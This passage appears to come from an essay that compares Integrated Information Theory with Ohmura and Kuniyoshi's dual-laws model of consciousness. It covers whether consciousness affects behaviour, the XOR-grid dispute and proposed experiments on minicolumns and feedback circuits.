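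φₛ is also higher at the macro level in the paper's two larger examples. In the system where the pairs AB and CD act as units, it rises from 0.044 for the best micro system to 1.004. In an eight-element system that forms two black boxes, it rises from 0.135 to 1.118. But these figures depend on the current definition of φₛ, and *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, also from 2026, re-examines the two gates with an updated φₛ.

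### Whether consciousness does anything

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi think a theory of consciousness should explain how the structures it describes help to produce behaviour. They argue that theories such as IIT give ever richer accounts of internal structure without explaining its role in behaviour, which leaves the structure "theoretically ineffective". They cite the "unfolding argument" of Adrien Doerig and colleagues, in which a network with feedback can be replaced by a larger one without feedback that gives the same responses to the same inputs. IIT counts only the first network as conscious, although both behave the same way.

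In the dual-laws model, consciousness requires self-referential feedback control. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi compare the index sequence's selection of functions to attention and place the physical correlates of consciousness only in the networks selected at the time. They call the presence of consciousness "inherently binary" because it stops when the feedback stops.

They also say that IIT's idea of causation differs from Pearl and Woodward's interventionist one. This claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematics in *Intrinsic units*, which defines its transition probabilities with Pearl's do-operator and calculates causes separately from effects. However, IIT's macro interventions, like Hoel's, meet only Woodward's relaxed standard.

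Supporters of IIT can answer the main charge by distinguishing φₛ from what it measures. φₛ measures the causal power of a set of units, and the units do the causing. Similarly, an engine turns the wheels even though its power rating does not. On this view, consciousness is not an extra cause acting on the neurons.

In *A macro agent and its actions* (2020), Albantakis, Massari and colleagues try to show that such macro units can cause behaviour. Their simulated agent has to catch falling blocks of two sizes and avoid blocks of two other sizes, and it makes the right choice 97.7% of the time. The agent can be described as two sensors, three hidden elements and two motors at the macro level, or as 72 logic gates at the micro level, which take four steps to do what the macro elements do in one. Φ is higher at the macro level than at the micro level.

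To move right, the agent must have one motor off and the other on. Albantakis and colleagues trace the causes of this action and find micro causes for parts of it, but a single cause for the whole action only at the macro level. This gives macro states a role in explaining what the agent does. A reductionist can reply that two motor events need two causes, and that once we have found both causes, the combination needs no further cause.

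The example also seems to conflict with the 2026 rules. The gates inside each hidden element pass signals in only one direction, so the group has a φₛ of zero and could not form an intrinsic unit. IIT's supporters need a new example in which the units pass the current test and still explain an action better than their constituents do.

The argument from identical behaviour also counts against the dual-laws model. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that internal mechanisms, not inputs and outputs, should determine whether a system is conscious. A system without their feedback mechanism could then behave exactly like one that has it but differ in consciousness. If this means that integrated information makes no difference to behaviour, the same is true of self-referential feedback.

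Their account of what consciousness does has a further gap. They distinguish the mechanism that generates consciousness from the effects of consciousness, and propose that consciousness acts by changing the index sequence, which redirects attention. But the selected functions, which are supposed to model consciousness, do not appear in the law for the index sequences, so the model as written gives consciousness no way to redirect attention.

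### Where each theory finds consciousness

According to Albantakis's slides, the cerebellum has about 70 billion neurons but plays no part in consciousness, while the cerebral cortex has about 16 billion and includes the most likely site of consciousness, a region toward the back. In IIT, how neurons are connected matters more than how many there are. In the dual-laws model, the feedback mechanism matters rather than any particular region.

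| Case | IIT | Dual-laws model |
|---|---|---|
| Awake human brain | Conscious at the grain with the highest φₛ | Conscious in the selected networks while the feedback runs |
| Large grid of XOR gates | Conscious | Not conscious |
| Network with no feedback | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Partial loss of consciousness | A lower φₛ | Possibly rapid switching between on and off |

The sharpest disagreement is over a grid of XOR gates. Aaronson had argued that IIT must be wrong because it implies that very simple networks are conscious. Tononi accepted the implication and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious, as Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. The grid's Φ is roughly the number of gates along one side, so it grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi do not discuss this case, but a grid with fixed wiring lacks the feedback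 they require. No experiment can settle the disagreement, because a grid cannot report an experience.

Brains offer better tests. *Intrinsic units* predicts that experience changes only when at least one unit changes its macro state. As an example, the paper suggests that the units might be minicolumns (narrow columns of cortical cells) with time steps of about 30 milliseconds. If so, a researcher could alter the timing or rate of firing inside a minicolumn without switching its macro state, and the person should notice no difference, even if the change affects other parts of the brain.

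The test is fair only if researchers identify the units first, which is extremely difficult. There are about 10⁷⁷ ways to define a two-state unit from four micro elements observed over two time steps, although building units up through intermediate levels reduces the number. Nobody knows a brain's full transition probabilities, and Marshall and his coauthors say that their principles can offer only heuristic guidance. If researchers instead choose the grain that best matches people's reports, they cannot then use those reports to confirm the theory.

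Albantakis proposed the more direct approach of stimulating neurons with light, recording the responses, and finding the scale at which the elements make the most difference to the system. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, looked for such a scale in fruit flies. The ratio of Φ in awake flies to Φ in anaesthetized ones peaked at 5 milliseconds, which is some evidence that time scale matters to the difference between waking and anaesthesia. But IIT's rule concerns the peak of Φ itself, and they found no such peak.

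Gradual changes in consciousness would not necessarily refute the claim that it is either present or absent. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, suggest that a system could switch between the two states so often that the result looks continuous. This is possible, but almost any observation will fit until they specify how fast the system switches. Sudden changes would not refute IIT either, because a small change in the brain can change which set of units has the most integrated information.

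The most informative experiment would stop the proposed feedback while changing as little else as possible. The dual-laws model predicts that consciousness would disappear, while IIT predicts that it would remain unless stopping the feedback also reduced φₛ enough to break up the complex. Researchers would first have to find the circuits that store and apply an index sequence, which nobody has yet identified.

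Ohmura and Kuniyoshi acknowledge that interventions of this kind are difficult in real brains, so they suggest building the two levels into simulations or robots. This could show which abilities depend on the feedback. It would provide much weaker evidence about experience, which they also acknowledge is generally difficult to verify from outside.
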